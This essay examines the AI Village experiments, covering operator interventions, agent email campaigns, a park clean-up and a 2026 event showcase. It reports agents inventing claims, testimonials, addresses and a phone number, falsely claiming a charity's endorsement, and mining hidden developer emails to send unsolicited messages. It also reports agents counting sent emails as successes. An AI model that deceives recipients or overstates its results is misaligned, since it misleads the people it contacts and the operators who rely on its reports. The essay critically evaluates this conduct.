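*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed academic treatment of projects like this. It defines an "open-world evaluation" as a test in which an AI agent attempts a long, untidy task in a real setting, and researchers study closely how it went instead of calculating a score over many short tasks. Tekofsky of AI Digest is one of the paper's 18 authors.

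The paper includes a survey of ten such projects, with a column for the role people played. It lists both the AI Village and Claude Plays Pokémon, a live stream in which one of Anthropic's models played a video game, as "Setup-only". Other projects are labeled "Monitoring", "Collaborative" or "Mixed".

The authors do not define these labels. The closest they come to an explanation is in one of their five features for recognising an open-world evaluation, which is whether people may step in, "beyond merely setting up the environment", when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. This suggests that "Setup-only" means people prepared the computers and accounts and then left the agents alone.

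That does not describe the June event. Leaving aside the announcement of the goal, operators are known to have stepped in with guidance or corrections at least seven times:

- On 14 May, Binksmith asked the agents to stop using Google Docs to record things.
- On 15 May, he told them that they had no credit card.
- On 19 May, he told o4-mini to stop making things up.
- A few days later, he intervened when Gemini could not stop announcing that it would stop.
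- On 10 June, he ended the venue search.
- On 13 June, he corrected the belief about lost sign-ups.
- Before the reading, the operators offered someone to film and told the agents to find anyone else they needed.

Seven messages in a little over five weeks is not many. The rate is near the bottom of the one to four steering messages a week that Binksmith reports for 2026, although in 2026 the agents ran for 20 hours a week instead of ten. The actual number for 2025 may be higher, since the published accounts mention only the messages that seemed worth reporting. The messages, especially the one about the park, affected the June event too much for it to count as a hands-off experiment.

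The label "Setup-only" may suit the Village better as a summary of a whole year. Kapoor and colleagues cover the period up to March 2026, and the public could not write in the chat for more than half of that time. They mention in-person events among the Village's goals but do not discuss the reading. Even for the later months, the label is not quite accurate if operators were still sending steering messages. It would mislead readers who took it to mean that the agents had arranged the Dolores Park event without guidance.

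The paper observes that human intervention often decides whether such a project succeeds, and warns that headline results can overstate an agent's autonomy unless someone carefully records who stepped in. It recommends allowing people to help with incidental obstacles, while documenting when, why and how they helped.

They followed this advice in an experiment in which an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 built a simple iPhone app and submitted it to Apple's App Store. People intervened five times, and the researchers sorted the interventions by cause so that readers can see how much of the result was the agent's own work. They attributed four to Apple's rules, their own requirement to approve the release, or a software crash. They attributed the other to the agent, which could not find login details it had already received.

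The interventions in the Dolores Park event can be sorted the same way. The offer to phone the library dealt with a missing tool, and restoring a login dealt with a restriction of the set-up. The correction about lost sign-ups dealt with the agents' own error. The park instruction is a mixture, because the agents couldn't control their lack of money and legal status but could have changed the plan in response. Most of the interventions that mattered therefore belong in the same category as the lost login details, as help with something the agents should have been able to do.

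The App Store experiment is also relevant to whether asking people for help should count in an agent's favour. The agent asked for help with the login details but invented a telephone number when Apple's form required one. The researchers suspect that their own instructions contributed, because they had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help. Treating every request as a failure can give an agent a reason to make things up. By that reasoning, Sonnet behaved better by asking someone to make a phone call than o3 did by claiming to have a phone, even though o3 seemed more independent.

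Kapoor and colleagues also offer the best defence of the park instruction. They argue that intervention can reveal the most an agent can do, which a test would miss if it ended at the first obstacle. If Binksmith had stayed silent, the project might have ended as a failed search for a room, and nobody would have learned that the agents could recruit three volunteers in two days or repair a story while an audience waited. However, the intervention also means that the result describes a favourable case. They note that a single success shows that something is possible but not how often it would happen.

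Outside researchers can now check much of this. Binksmith announced in 2026 that AI Digest had released transcripts from more than a year of the Village, and he suggested measuring which agents most often overstated their success. If the transcripts cover May and June 2025, a researcher could count every operator message, work out how many hours the agents lost to visitors, and see whether any agent thought of a park before Binksmith did.

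## Emailing strangers and recruiting park cleaners, October 2025 to February 2026

The agents sent eight emails to venues in five weeks for the Dolores Park reading. Later agents in the Village wrote to far more people, most of whom had never heard of the project. After people complained, the operators restricted whom the agents could contact. A few weeks later, the operators asked the agents to get a park cleaned, so the agents had to find volunteers without emailing strangers.

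### Emails to charities

In October 2025, the operators gave the agents the goal of reducing global poverty, which ran for two weeks. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), another AI-written summary, the agents built online tools that help people find out which government benefits they qualify for. Claude Opus 4.1's version covered more than 15 programmes in six countries. They planned to announce it on Reddit, but Reddit blocked them. They asked for a human helper to post for them, and on 28 October Zak, one of the operators, told them there might not be one.

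Gemini 2.5 Pro told the team to email charities instead. By the end of the day, the agents had contacted more than 50 organisations. The next morning they found automatic replies, some bounced emails and a polite refusal from Heifer International. They sent reminders with "TODAY ONLY" deadlines and wrote to more than 20 other organisations, but received no further answers.

The newsletter AI Village reports that two members of Heifer's staff sent refusals, one to Opus 4.1 and the other to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Opus repeated this false claim of endorsement and eventually told charities that Heifer was using the tool around the world.

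The lack of replies is weak evidence of what the charities thought of the tool. According to the newsletter, the agents tried to send about 300 emails across the poverty goal and a later goal, in which they promoted a word game to journalists and podcast hosts. They had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Some of the automatic replies gave a response time of up to five working days, but the goal ended two days later.

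Most of the emails contained false claims, so charities that did read them often had good reason to ignore them. In the game campaign, the Claude agents were typically accurate at first and began inventing things after five to ten emails. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, made up testimonials from teachers. The Claude models had invented far less than o3 during the 2025 event, but they had sent few emails then and had little to boast about. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, according to the newsletter.

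### The thank-you emails

On 22 December, Binksmith asked the ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed they appreciated it. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 thank-you emails to software developers on the first day, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24.

The agents verified that they had sent each email by looking for Gmail's confirmation message and then checking that the number of emails in the "Sent" folder had gone up by one. This did not measure what Binksmith had asked for. The summary gives a total of 157 acts by Christmas Day but only one confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair-caning business. Its headline refers to "hundreds" of emails, which is hard to reconcile with that total unless the agents left many of them out of the count.

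Some of the developers had not made their addresses public. Opus discovered that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub reveals the author's email address, even if the author's profile hides it. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the Village's logs to reconstruct how Opus wrote to Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go. Opus reported its progress in the chat on Christmas morning, in San Francisco time:

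1. At 10:37 it had found Pike's address and typed it into a new email, but its computer session had ended.
2. At 10:39 it had added the subject line, and the session had ended again.
3. At 10:42 it had typed six paragraphs about his career, without checking that they had appeared.
4. At 10:43 it had sent the email and confirmed that its "Sent" folder now held 59 messages instead of 58.

Opus had already thanked Anders Hejlsberg of Microsoft at 10:14 and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, at 10:28. It started looking for a fourth person as soon as it had finished thanking Pike. In the messages that Willison reproduces, it never considered whether Pike would want the email.

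Pike responded with a furious post on the social network Bluesky. Dan Abramov, a well-known JavaScript developer, asked Opus to tell the whole Village that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'", and van Rossum answered "Stop." AI Digest's summary places both replies at 10:10 on Christmas morning, but Opus had not yet written to van Rossum by then.

Willison objected to the operators letting the agents email strangers without a person reviewing the messages first, not to the agents making mistakes, which he thought inevitable. Binksmith replied that AI Digest wanted to see how well agents handle real tasks, including organising in-person events, and that the agents needed email for this. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that the operators should probably have acted earlier, when the agents began writing to organisations about poverty.

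Binksmith is right that each email was only a small burden on its recipient, but the benefit was also small. More than a hundred emails produced one warm reply, and the recipients had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

### The rule on contacting people

At 10 a.m. on 26 December, Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The operators added the same instruction to the agents' prompts that day. The agents started preparing contributions to other people's software instead. Thirty-seven minutes after his first message, Binksmith also ruled out GitHub comments and pull requests, which are proposed changes to someone else's code.

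The agents stopped both activities and wrote a guide to kindness based on consent. A member of the public suggested a website where people could ask the agents for help, and the agents built a working form within hours. They then asked Binksmith to approve it, but he did not answer before they stopped for the day.

By spring 2026, the operators allowed agents to contact strangers if they got permission first. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the rule in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, written during the anniversary fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders. The agents had asked to publicise the campaign on sites including Reddit and the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, and were waiting for the operators to review the requests. Meanwhile, they posted on Twitter, the programmers' site DEV.to and websites for AI agents.

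According to Binksmith's FAQ, an agent requests approval by submitting the recipient's name and the text through a special tool, and the operators approve the request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. Agents do not need approval to answer people who wrote to them first or to contact AI systems outside the Village.

AI Digest does not say when the tool was introduced. The ban on unsolicited emails began on 26 December 2025, and the approval requirement was in place by the spring fundraiser.

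Both versions rely on the agents following instructions, because an agent with a web browser could contact someone without using the tool. Willison noted a similar problem with taking away the agents' Google accounts, because they could try to sign up for free email elsewhere.

The December rule would have made little difference to recruitment for the Dolores Park reading, because all three volunteers contacted the agents first, by signing up or answering a tweet.

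### Choosing two parks from complaint data

On Monday 9 February 2026, the agents began a new goal, to adopt a park and get it cleaned. They had four hours a day for five days. The date follows from AI Digest's day count, in which the goal started on Day 314.

According to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, an AI-written summary, the agents compared complaints to 311, the service for reporting problems such as litter in New York and San Francisco. They chose Devoe Park in the Bronx and Mission Dolores Park, the site of the 2025 reading. They avoided another long venue search like the one in 2025, partly because the goal already specified a park.

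The case for Devoe Park was weaker than the agents made it seem. The summary lists 260 litter complaints for the park, but Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in its message that the figure was for the park's zip code. A zip code also covers streets and buildings, so the complaints don't show that the park itself was dirty. For Dolores Park, the agents found 23 cases about rubbish in 30 days, fewer than one a day. A recent photograph of each park would have been better evidence that it needed cleaning.

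### Looking for volunteers

Several agents submitted formal requests for human helpers at both parks, but nobody responded over the next several days. The summary concludes that people respond better when they choose to take part than when AI agents formally ask them. The unanswered requests are weak evidence for this, because the operators had warned in October that they might not have any helpers.

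The agents also spent hours on a Google Form for sign-ups, as the 2025 team had done. They couldn't work out who had created it or how to see the responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been on that team, kept posting broken links and apologised for its "catastrophic failures".

The agents had planned to publicise the clean-ups on two Twitter accounts that they believed belonged to Claude agents, but they could not use either one. GPT-5.2 looked one up and found that it did not exist. The agents may have misremembered the names, since Claude agents had run Twitter accounts in 2025.

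The agents wrote safety protocols, templates for collecting evidence and procedures for monitoring the work when they had almost no volunteers. Some preparation was sensible because litter can include broken glass or needles. But the agents wrote far more than a group of a dozen needed, and each extra document could contain mistakes that nobody noticed.

The agents' articles about litter were more useful. On Wednesday, Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the second Dolores Park volunteer had said one of them, about why parks stay dirty, caught their attention. That is direct evidence that the agents' writing recruited someone, though it is only one person's comment.

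### The supporter who cleaned a park in Philadelphia

The agents got their most important help from a woman named Alice, who used the name bearsharktopus-dev on GitHub. She offered to spread the word on Tumblr. In her tags on a post there, she wrote that she loved the project as a way to inspire community. She preferred this kind of AI to the kind that companies push into every part of people's lives.

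The agents had no working Twitter account for the campaign and, as far as is known, were still under the December ban on emailing strangers. But Alice could recommend the clean-up to her own readers, who had more reason to listen to her than to an unknown AI system. Schiavo may have done the same for the 2025 reading.

By Thursday 12 February, Alice had also cleaned a park in Philadelphia on her own initiative. She sent the agents a report with before-and-after photographs. Hers was the project's first documented clean-up, and AI Digest's summary attributes it to the agents' articles.

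The agents deserve some credit, because Alice would probably not have cleaned the park that week without them. However, they had not asked her to go or chosen the park, which was not one of the two they had adopted. Alice was also already enthusiastic about the project, so her clean-up is weak evidence that the articles could persuade someone less interested in AI.

Alice then organised a group of four for Devoe Park. At least two other people, Jake and Caleb, confirmed on the project's GitHub page that they would come. On Friday morning, Alice joked on the page that "the robots" still had to figure out that everyone was coming at noon on Saturday. The volunteers had evidently agreed on a time among themselves before the agents noticed.

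### The wrong address and the city's notice period

On Thursday, two days before the clean-up, Gemini 3 Pro discovered that all the agents' documents about Devoe Park gave the wrong address. Anyone who followed it would have ended up at Fort Independence Park, three miles away according to the summary. The agents had to correct the address in dozens of files because they hadn't kept the practical details on a single page.

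The agents found this mistake themselves, whereas in 2025 people had to tell them about broken links and a faulty form. The correction may not have reached every volunteer, because email filters quarantined many of the confirmation emails the agents sent on Friday. That day the agents also found the wrong date in the calendar file, an error they had fixed before.

San Francisco's Recreation and Park Department told the agents that it needed three to four weeks' notice to coordinate a clean-up at Dolores Park. Even a request on the first day of the goal would have meant waiting until March. By Thursday only three people had volunteered for Dolores Park, compared with six for Devoe Park, and the agents decided to postpone the San Francisco clean-up and concentrate on the one in the Bronx.

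The February agents made a better decision than the 2025 team had during its venue search, giving up an unworkable plan within days. AI Digest's summary mentions no operator telling them to do so. The choice was easier because they had a second park ready. The summary also mentions no contact with New York's parks department, so the agents may have avoided a similar delay in the Bronx only because they did not ask the department.

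### The planned Saturday at Devoe Park

By the end of Friday 13 February, the agents had 13 sign-ups, ten for Devoe Park and three for Dolores Park, where the clean-up was no longer going ahead. Devoe Park had gained four sign-ups since Thursday, and all four may have come from Alice's group.

AI Digest's accounts don't include the turnout on Saturday 14 February. Its summary ends on Friday, the day before the planned clean-up, but already credits the agents with "successfully recruiting real humans to clean a park". That was premature, since people who sign up for a free event often stay at home. Binksmith also lists organising a park clean-up in the FAQ as an example of what the agents do, but doesn't say whether this one took place or how many people came. The agents had prepared to review it the following Monday, so the project's GitHub pages are the most likely place to find an attendance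 figure.

The ten sign-ups are a poor basis for estimating turnout. The 2025 reading drew far more people than had signed up two days before, but many of them were Schiavo's acquaintances, and a reading on a June evening is more appealing than picking up litter in February. Alice is the best reason to expect that someone came to Devoe Park, because she had already cleaned one park without being asked. Her group was also a large share of the ten, so a change in her plans could have cut turnout by almost half.

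## The showcase at The Fold, June 2026

On Monday 8 June 2026, four months after the park clean-up, the operators asked a team of newer agents to organise an event at a venue in San Francisco. In a message, Tekofsky let the agents choose the kind of event and asked them to bring "as many excited people along as possible". Tekofsky also gave them a week of Schiavo's time and $1,000, which Schiavo would spend for them on request.

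According to AI Digest, the agents could reach Schiavo in the group chat from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. She could object to their plans or suggest alternatives, but her role was to support their aims rather than her own. She had volunteered in 2025, but this time the operators provided her help.

The team consisted of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, joined on the second day. Binksmith explains that the operators usually put the most capable model from each leading company and the best open-source model together in a separate chat room, so that weaker agents do not distract them. The other agents spent the week in a second room, where their goal was to surprise each other.

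Models had improved considerably since the reading in Dolores Park. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5.5 scores higher on it than o3, which led the venue search in 2025. The index is a poor guide to some skills that agents need at an event, such as answering on cue in front of an audience.

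The showcase is less well documented than the 2025 reading. AI Digest's front page, *Interactive AI explainers*, lists a recap of the reading but none of the showcase, and Schiavo does not appear to have published an account of it. The main source is a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which carries the usual warning about inaccuracies. The same model powered one of the agents in the second room.

### From an idea to a tested room in five days

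GPT-5.5 proposed a "Human × AI Field Day" and Opus 4.8 proposed an "AI Village Showcase & Meetup". The agents had merged the two ideas before Schiavo greeted them. She offered them The Fold, which holds about 150 people, or Vivarium, which holds about 300. They unanimously chose The Fold, and she signed the rental agreement. By mid-afternoon they had a venue, a date (Saturday 13 June, from 7 to 10 p.m.) and an invitation page on Partiful.

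The 2025 team spent about four weeks looking for a room, but the agents' speed on this first day is weak evidence of better models. Schiavo knew which places were available and could sign a contract, so the agents only had to choose between two options. Partiful's text-message check also stopped o3 in 2025, and AI Digest does not say whether an agent or Schiavo got past it this time.

The agents checked their work better than the earlier teams had. Opus 4.8 noticed that their address for The Fold was on 29th Street instead of 26th Street, and corrected it before the mistake went onto all the flyers. In February, an earlier team had found a wrong address only two days before the clean-up, after copying it into dozens of files.

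The June team could easily have had the same trouble. GPT-5.5 alone made about twenty additions to the shared files on Monday, including food plans, volunteer templates and a ranking of journalists. On Tuesday Schiavo asked the agents to remove the duplication, and they reduced their instructions to one main document.

Fable 5 arrived that afternoon and went through all the event materials in the role of "Sam", a shy guest with no technical background who would not ask for help. It found several faults:

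- A guest working alone at one of the activity stations could get stuck, with no alternative to fall back on.
- The schedule sign showed old times.
- A web page of games had been broken since a pasting mistake on 4 June.

The agents fixed all of these the same day. A similar test in 2025 might have caught the missing text in *Resonance*.

Fable 5 also built two interactive web pages. The first, Prompt Relay, was ready for Schiavo to test on Tuesday. Schiavo suggested the second, the Artifact Wall, where guests could submit short pieces such as haikus and headlines from their phones to appear on a projected page. On Wednesday the operators gave the agents hosting tools and databases so their websites could store what visitors typed. Most of the agents' earlier pages could only display fixed content.

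Schiavo ran errands and also influenced the design. She persuaded the agents to drop their rule against QR codes on printed material and made header images with a Google image generator. Fable 5 then caught two serious errors in the print files just before Wednesday's deadline.

Schiavo did the physical work. She shopped at Costco and had the printing done at FedEx after her home printer broke. On Friday she went to The Fold and tested the slides, Wi-Fi, projector, microphones, QR codes and both web pages. Fable 5 declared the digital part ready only after these tests. A year earlier, Schiavo had received the slides less than an hour before the reading.

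The agents' schedule in 2026 made this cooperation much easier. They were still working in the late afternoon and shared a chat with Schiavo, so she often got an answer within minutes. In 2025, she had written to them while they were offline.

The agents rehearsed one of the live demonstrations on Thursday in a chat room that the operators had opened for the event. Opus 4.8 directed, and all four agents delivered their parts in order in under two and a half minutes. Schiavo, who would give the cues at the event, was out shopping, so the agents could only practise following each other.

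### Fable 5 loses access

On Saturday the operators told the agents that Fable 5 could not take part. Anthropic had suspended all access to the model because of an export control directive from the US government. AI Digest's summary places the message at midnight, but its time stamp of 00:03 is probably in Universal Time, which would be 5:03 p.m. in San Francisco, about two hours before the doors opened.

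Losing Fable 5 did limited damage because it had finished most of its work. Prompt Relay and the Artifact Wall, which it had written, were ordinary software and kept running without it. Opus 4.8 took over responsibility for faults in both, and GPT-5.5 prepared a backup script. It is unknown whether Fable 5 would have handled the live part of the evening better than the other agents, since its best work had been testing and building beforehand.

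Fable 5 was back in the Village by 6 July, when it began selling merchandise, according to AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026).

### Missed cues

Two of Schiavo's friends, Aimee and Noah, came to help with demonstrations and games. Opus 4.8 wrote them a one-page guide within minutes of her request. Gemini 3.5 Flash immediately announced the same file. AI Digest writes that the agents duplicated work like this several times that day.

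Half an hour before the doors opened, Gemini 3.5 Flash hid twelve test entries on the Artifact Wall. Opus 4.8 noticed two more entries, which were spam, but Gemini 3.5 Flash had paused and did not respond. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an agent in the second room, had been reading the team's messages and removed the spam entries.

The agents could now speak to the audience. The operators had added a command, "/tts" (short for text-to-speech), that turned a chat message into audio. The four-line welcome still went badly at first:

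1. At 7:30 p.m. Schiavo gave Opus 4.8 the cue for the first line.
2. Opus was busy updating its memory and took 69 seconds to respond. GPT-5.5 had to remind it.
3. The agents posted their lines without the speech command. A helper named George pointed this out, and they delivered them again.
4. Schiavo had to call on Kimi K2.6 twice before it gave the last line.

At 7:48 p.m. she started the demonstration the agents had rehearsed by asking them whom they were excited to see. GPT-5.5 answered before Opus could introduce the format, and Kimi did not answer when its turn came. Schiavo wrote to Kimi twice more, then suggested the others improvise. Opus said they would leave Kimi's answer "a happy mystery" and told the guests that the agents were most excited to see them.

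The memory system explains some of these delays, because an agent can't respond to a cue while it is writing up its notes. Kimi said it had missed its turn because it updated its memory in the middle of the demonstration. It suggested checking the chat every 15 seconds and never updating memory during a live part.

A more capable model might have updated its notes before the welcome, so the agents share responsibility for the problem. Perhaps the rehearsal didn't reveal the problem because it ended before any agent updated its memory.

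The Village's software also sent GPT-5.5 and Opus reminders that they were pausing too often. In its summary, AI Digest treats these reminders as a sign of slow responses, but an agent waiting for a cue has good reason to pause. In August the operators switched off a system that reminded agents about idling, after it had misfired dozens of times.

### The coat hanger and the agents' caution

In the most memorable part of the evening, which was unplanned, a guest named Toshi held a coat hanger up to the camera and the agents tried to identify it. Gemini 3.5 Flash mistook it for a utility knife, GPT-5.5 for cloth or a strap, and Opus 4.8 for a blank white rectangle.

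Three models from different companies gave three different answers, which suggests that both the picture and the models' vision were poor. The clearer failure was that all three sounded sure, according to AI Digest, when "I can't tell" would have been a good answer.

Toshi also complained that the event felt like a "generic AI creativity lab". Opus replied that the agents had planned everything to work on paper and with backups, partly because they could not see the room and were afraid of failing in front of people. It described the result as "agents over-optimizing to not embarrass ourselves". In the reviews the operators requested at the end of the night, an agent repeated that the agents had been too cautious because they were "narrating into a keyhole". It asked for a better way to perceive the room and proposed that if one agent went quiet for about 30 seconds, whoever had opened the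 segment should close it.

This explanation fits some of the preparation. Fable 5's test treated a missing fallback as a fault, and GPT-5.5 wrote a backup script on the last day. But an agent may be wrong about why it behaved as it did, and Opus gave this explanation after a guest had pressed it for a less generic answer. *Resonance* also relied on familiar ideas, even though GPT-4.1 wrote the first version before the team had a venue or an audience to worry about. The generic style is probably a habit of the models that a better camera would not change.

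Caution about the equipment was more sensible, because a printed sign still works when the Wi-Fi fails and the agents depended on people to fix anything in the room.

Guests submitted 13 pieces to the Artifact Wall the agents had built, including a plan for a "Blue Brine Banquet", a party for Dead Sea oceanographers at a dim sum restaurant. That is a high rate of participation for an audience of 15, though at least one name appears on two of the pieces. Schiavo showed the agents a cake that read "AI Village Feild Day". Opus pointed out that the humans had misspelled "field" and the agents had mistaken a coat hanger for a knife.

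### Turnout and other differences from 2025

| | Dolores Park, 2025 | The Fold, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From choice of goal to event | About five weeks | Six days |
| Running time in AI Digest's timeline | 48 hours | 36 hours |
| Venue | Park, after an operator instruction | Hall that Schiavo offered and rented |
| Money available | None | $1,000 |
| People working on site | Schiavo and a person filming | Schiavo and at least two friends |
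| Main errors beforehand | False mailing list, faulty form, gap in the story | Wrong address and print errors, corrected in time |
| Main failures on the night | Dead ends in the slides, failed pizza order | Missed cues, misidentified object |
| Sign-ups | 8 two days before | More than 70 |
| Guests | 23 | 15 |

About a third fewer people came than in 2025, despite the extra money and labour, and they filled a tenth of the room. As part of the goal, the operators had asked for as many people as possible.

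At most about one in five of the people who signed up came. In 2025, the audience was almost three times the number of sign-ups that Opus 4 had found two days before. AI Digest sent its newsletter on the night after the goal began, which helped bring sign-ups to 37, and they passed 50 on Tuesday. Some subscribers may have signed up from other cities or to show support, and accepting an invitation on Partiful takes little effort. The operators' publicity therefore probably raised sign-ups much more than attendance.

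AI Digest does not describe the showcase's audience, so it is unclear how many guests knew Schiavo, who may have brought much of the audience to the 2025 event.

The four agents that stayed for the whole week worked about 144 hours in total, or nearly ten per guest. The 2025 team spent eight or nine hours per guest, but the newer models produced far more material.

It is also hard to judge how well the agents used the budget, because AI Digest does not say what Schiavo spent or whether the rental came out of the $1,000. That sum would not have paid for The Melody SF, where the lowest quote in 2025 was $7,500. If she spent the full $1,000, the event cost about $67 per guest, not counting her time or the cost of running the models.

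### Better models or better help?

The newer agents organised a more elaborate event in a fifth of the time, but it is unclear from this comparison how much of the improvement came from better models. The 2025 team's largest obstacles were that it had no money, no one to sign for a room and no way to speak. For the newer agents, the operators removed the first two obstacles on the first day and the third soon after. A team led by o3 might also have chosen between Schiavo's two venues within an hour.

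Visitors could also no longer write in the chat, which prevented both distractions, such as errands about budgies, and outside offers of help, such as phoning a library. The 2026 agents had shared code storage and web hosting, while the 2025 team had struggled with the permissions on Google forms. The 2026 agents' standing instructions also included a reminder of the goal, and they could search the history, so forgetting did less harm.

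Some of the changes probably made the newer agents look worse, as the operators saw in the charity campaigns. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that the agents collected $510 in 2026, compared with about $2,000 in 2025, although they were much more capable and produced a promotional video. It attributes the fall mainly to a smaller human following. People could no longer take part in the chat, and agents had become common enough at work that an AI-run fundraiser was less of a novelty.

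The same explanation could account for the small audience at The Fold, since the novelty that helped in 2025 had probably faded. People who did not already follow the project also had less reason to attend a showcase of the Village's own work. The turnout is therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-5.5 is better or worse than o3 at attracting guests.

For the February clean-up, the agents used newer models than in 2025 but had no budget and no organiser working with them. They chose their parks quickly, but their preparations went much less smoothly than those in June. This suggests that Schiavo was responsible for much of the smooth preparation in June, although the February team also included older agents such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may explain some of the difference.

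A proper test would keep the help the same and change only the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still in the Village in the summer of 2026, so the operators could have given a team of older agents Schiavo's time and $1,000. They could also have asked the newer team to find a venue without either. AI Village compares the project to anthropology in a real village rather than a laboratory experiment, and points out that nobody can repeat a first AI-run fundraiser.

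The best evidence that the models had improved comes from work the agents did without new help. Opus 4.8 caught the wrong address, and Fable 5 decided to test the materials as a nervous guest would and found real faults. Earlier teams could have made the same checks with the tools they had. However, Schiavo's visit to the venue on Friday might have exposed some of the same faults in time, which limits what can be inferred.

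### No later event by mid-November

As of mid-November 2026, the showcase appears to be the Village's latest in-person event. At the end of June, the agents competed to be the best AI assistant, as AI Digest's *Compete to be the best AI Assistant!* (2026) describes. From 6 July to 6 November, each agent pursued its own goal. Since 11 November, their shared goal has been a census of the world's AI agents, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026).

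During the four months of individual goals, the agents disproved mathematical conjectures and published thousands of pages, but they still had trouble reaching people. AI Digest calls this the period's clearest gap, citing quarantined emails, unanswered requests for helpers and outreach that the operators refused to approve. The agents' most valuable relationships with outsiders either began when people approached them unprompted or took months of persistence.
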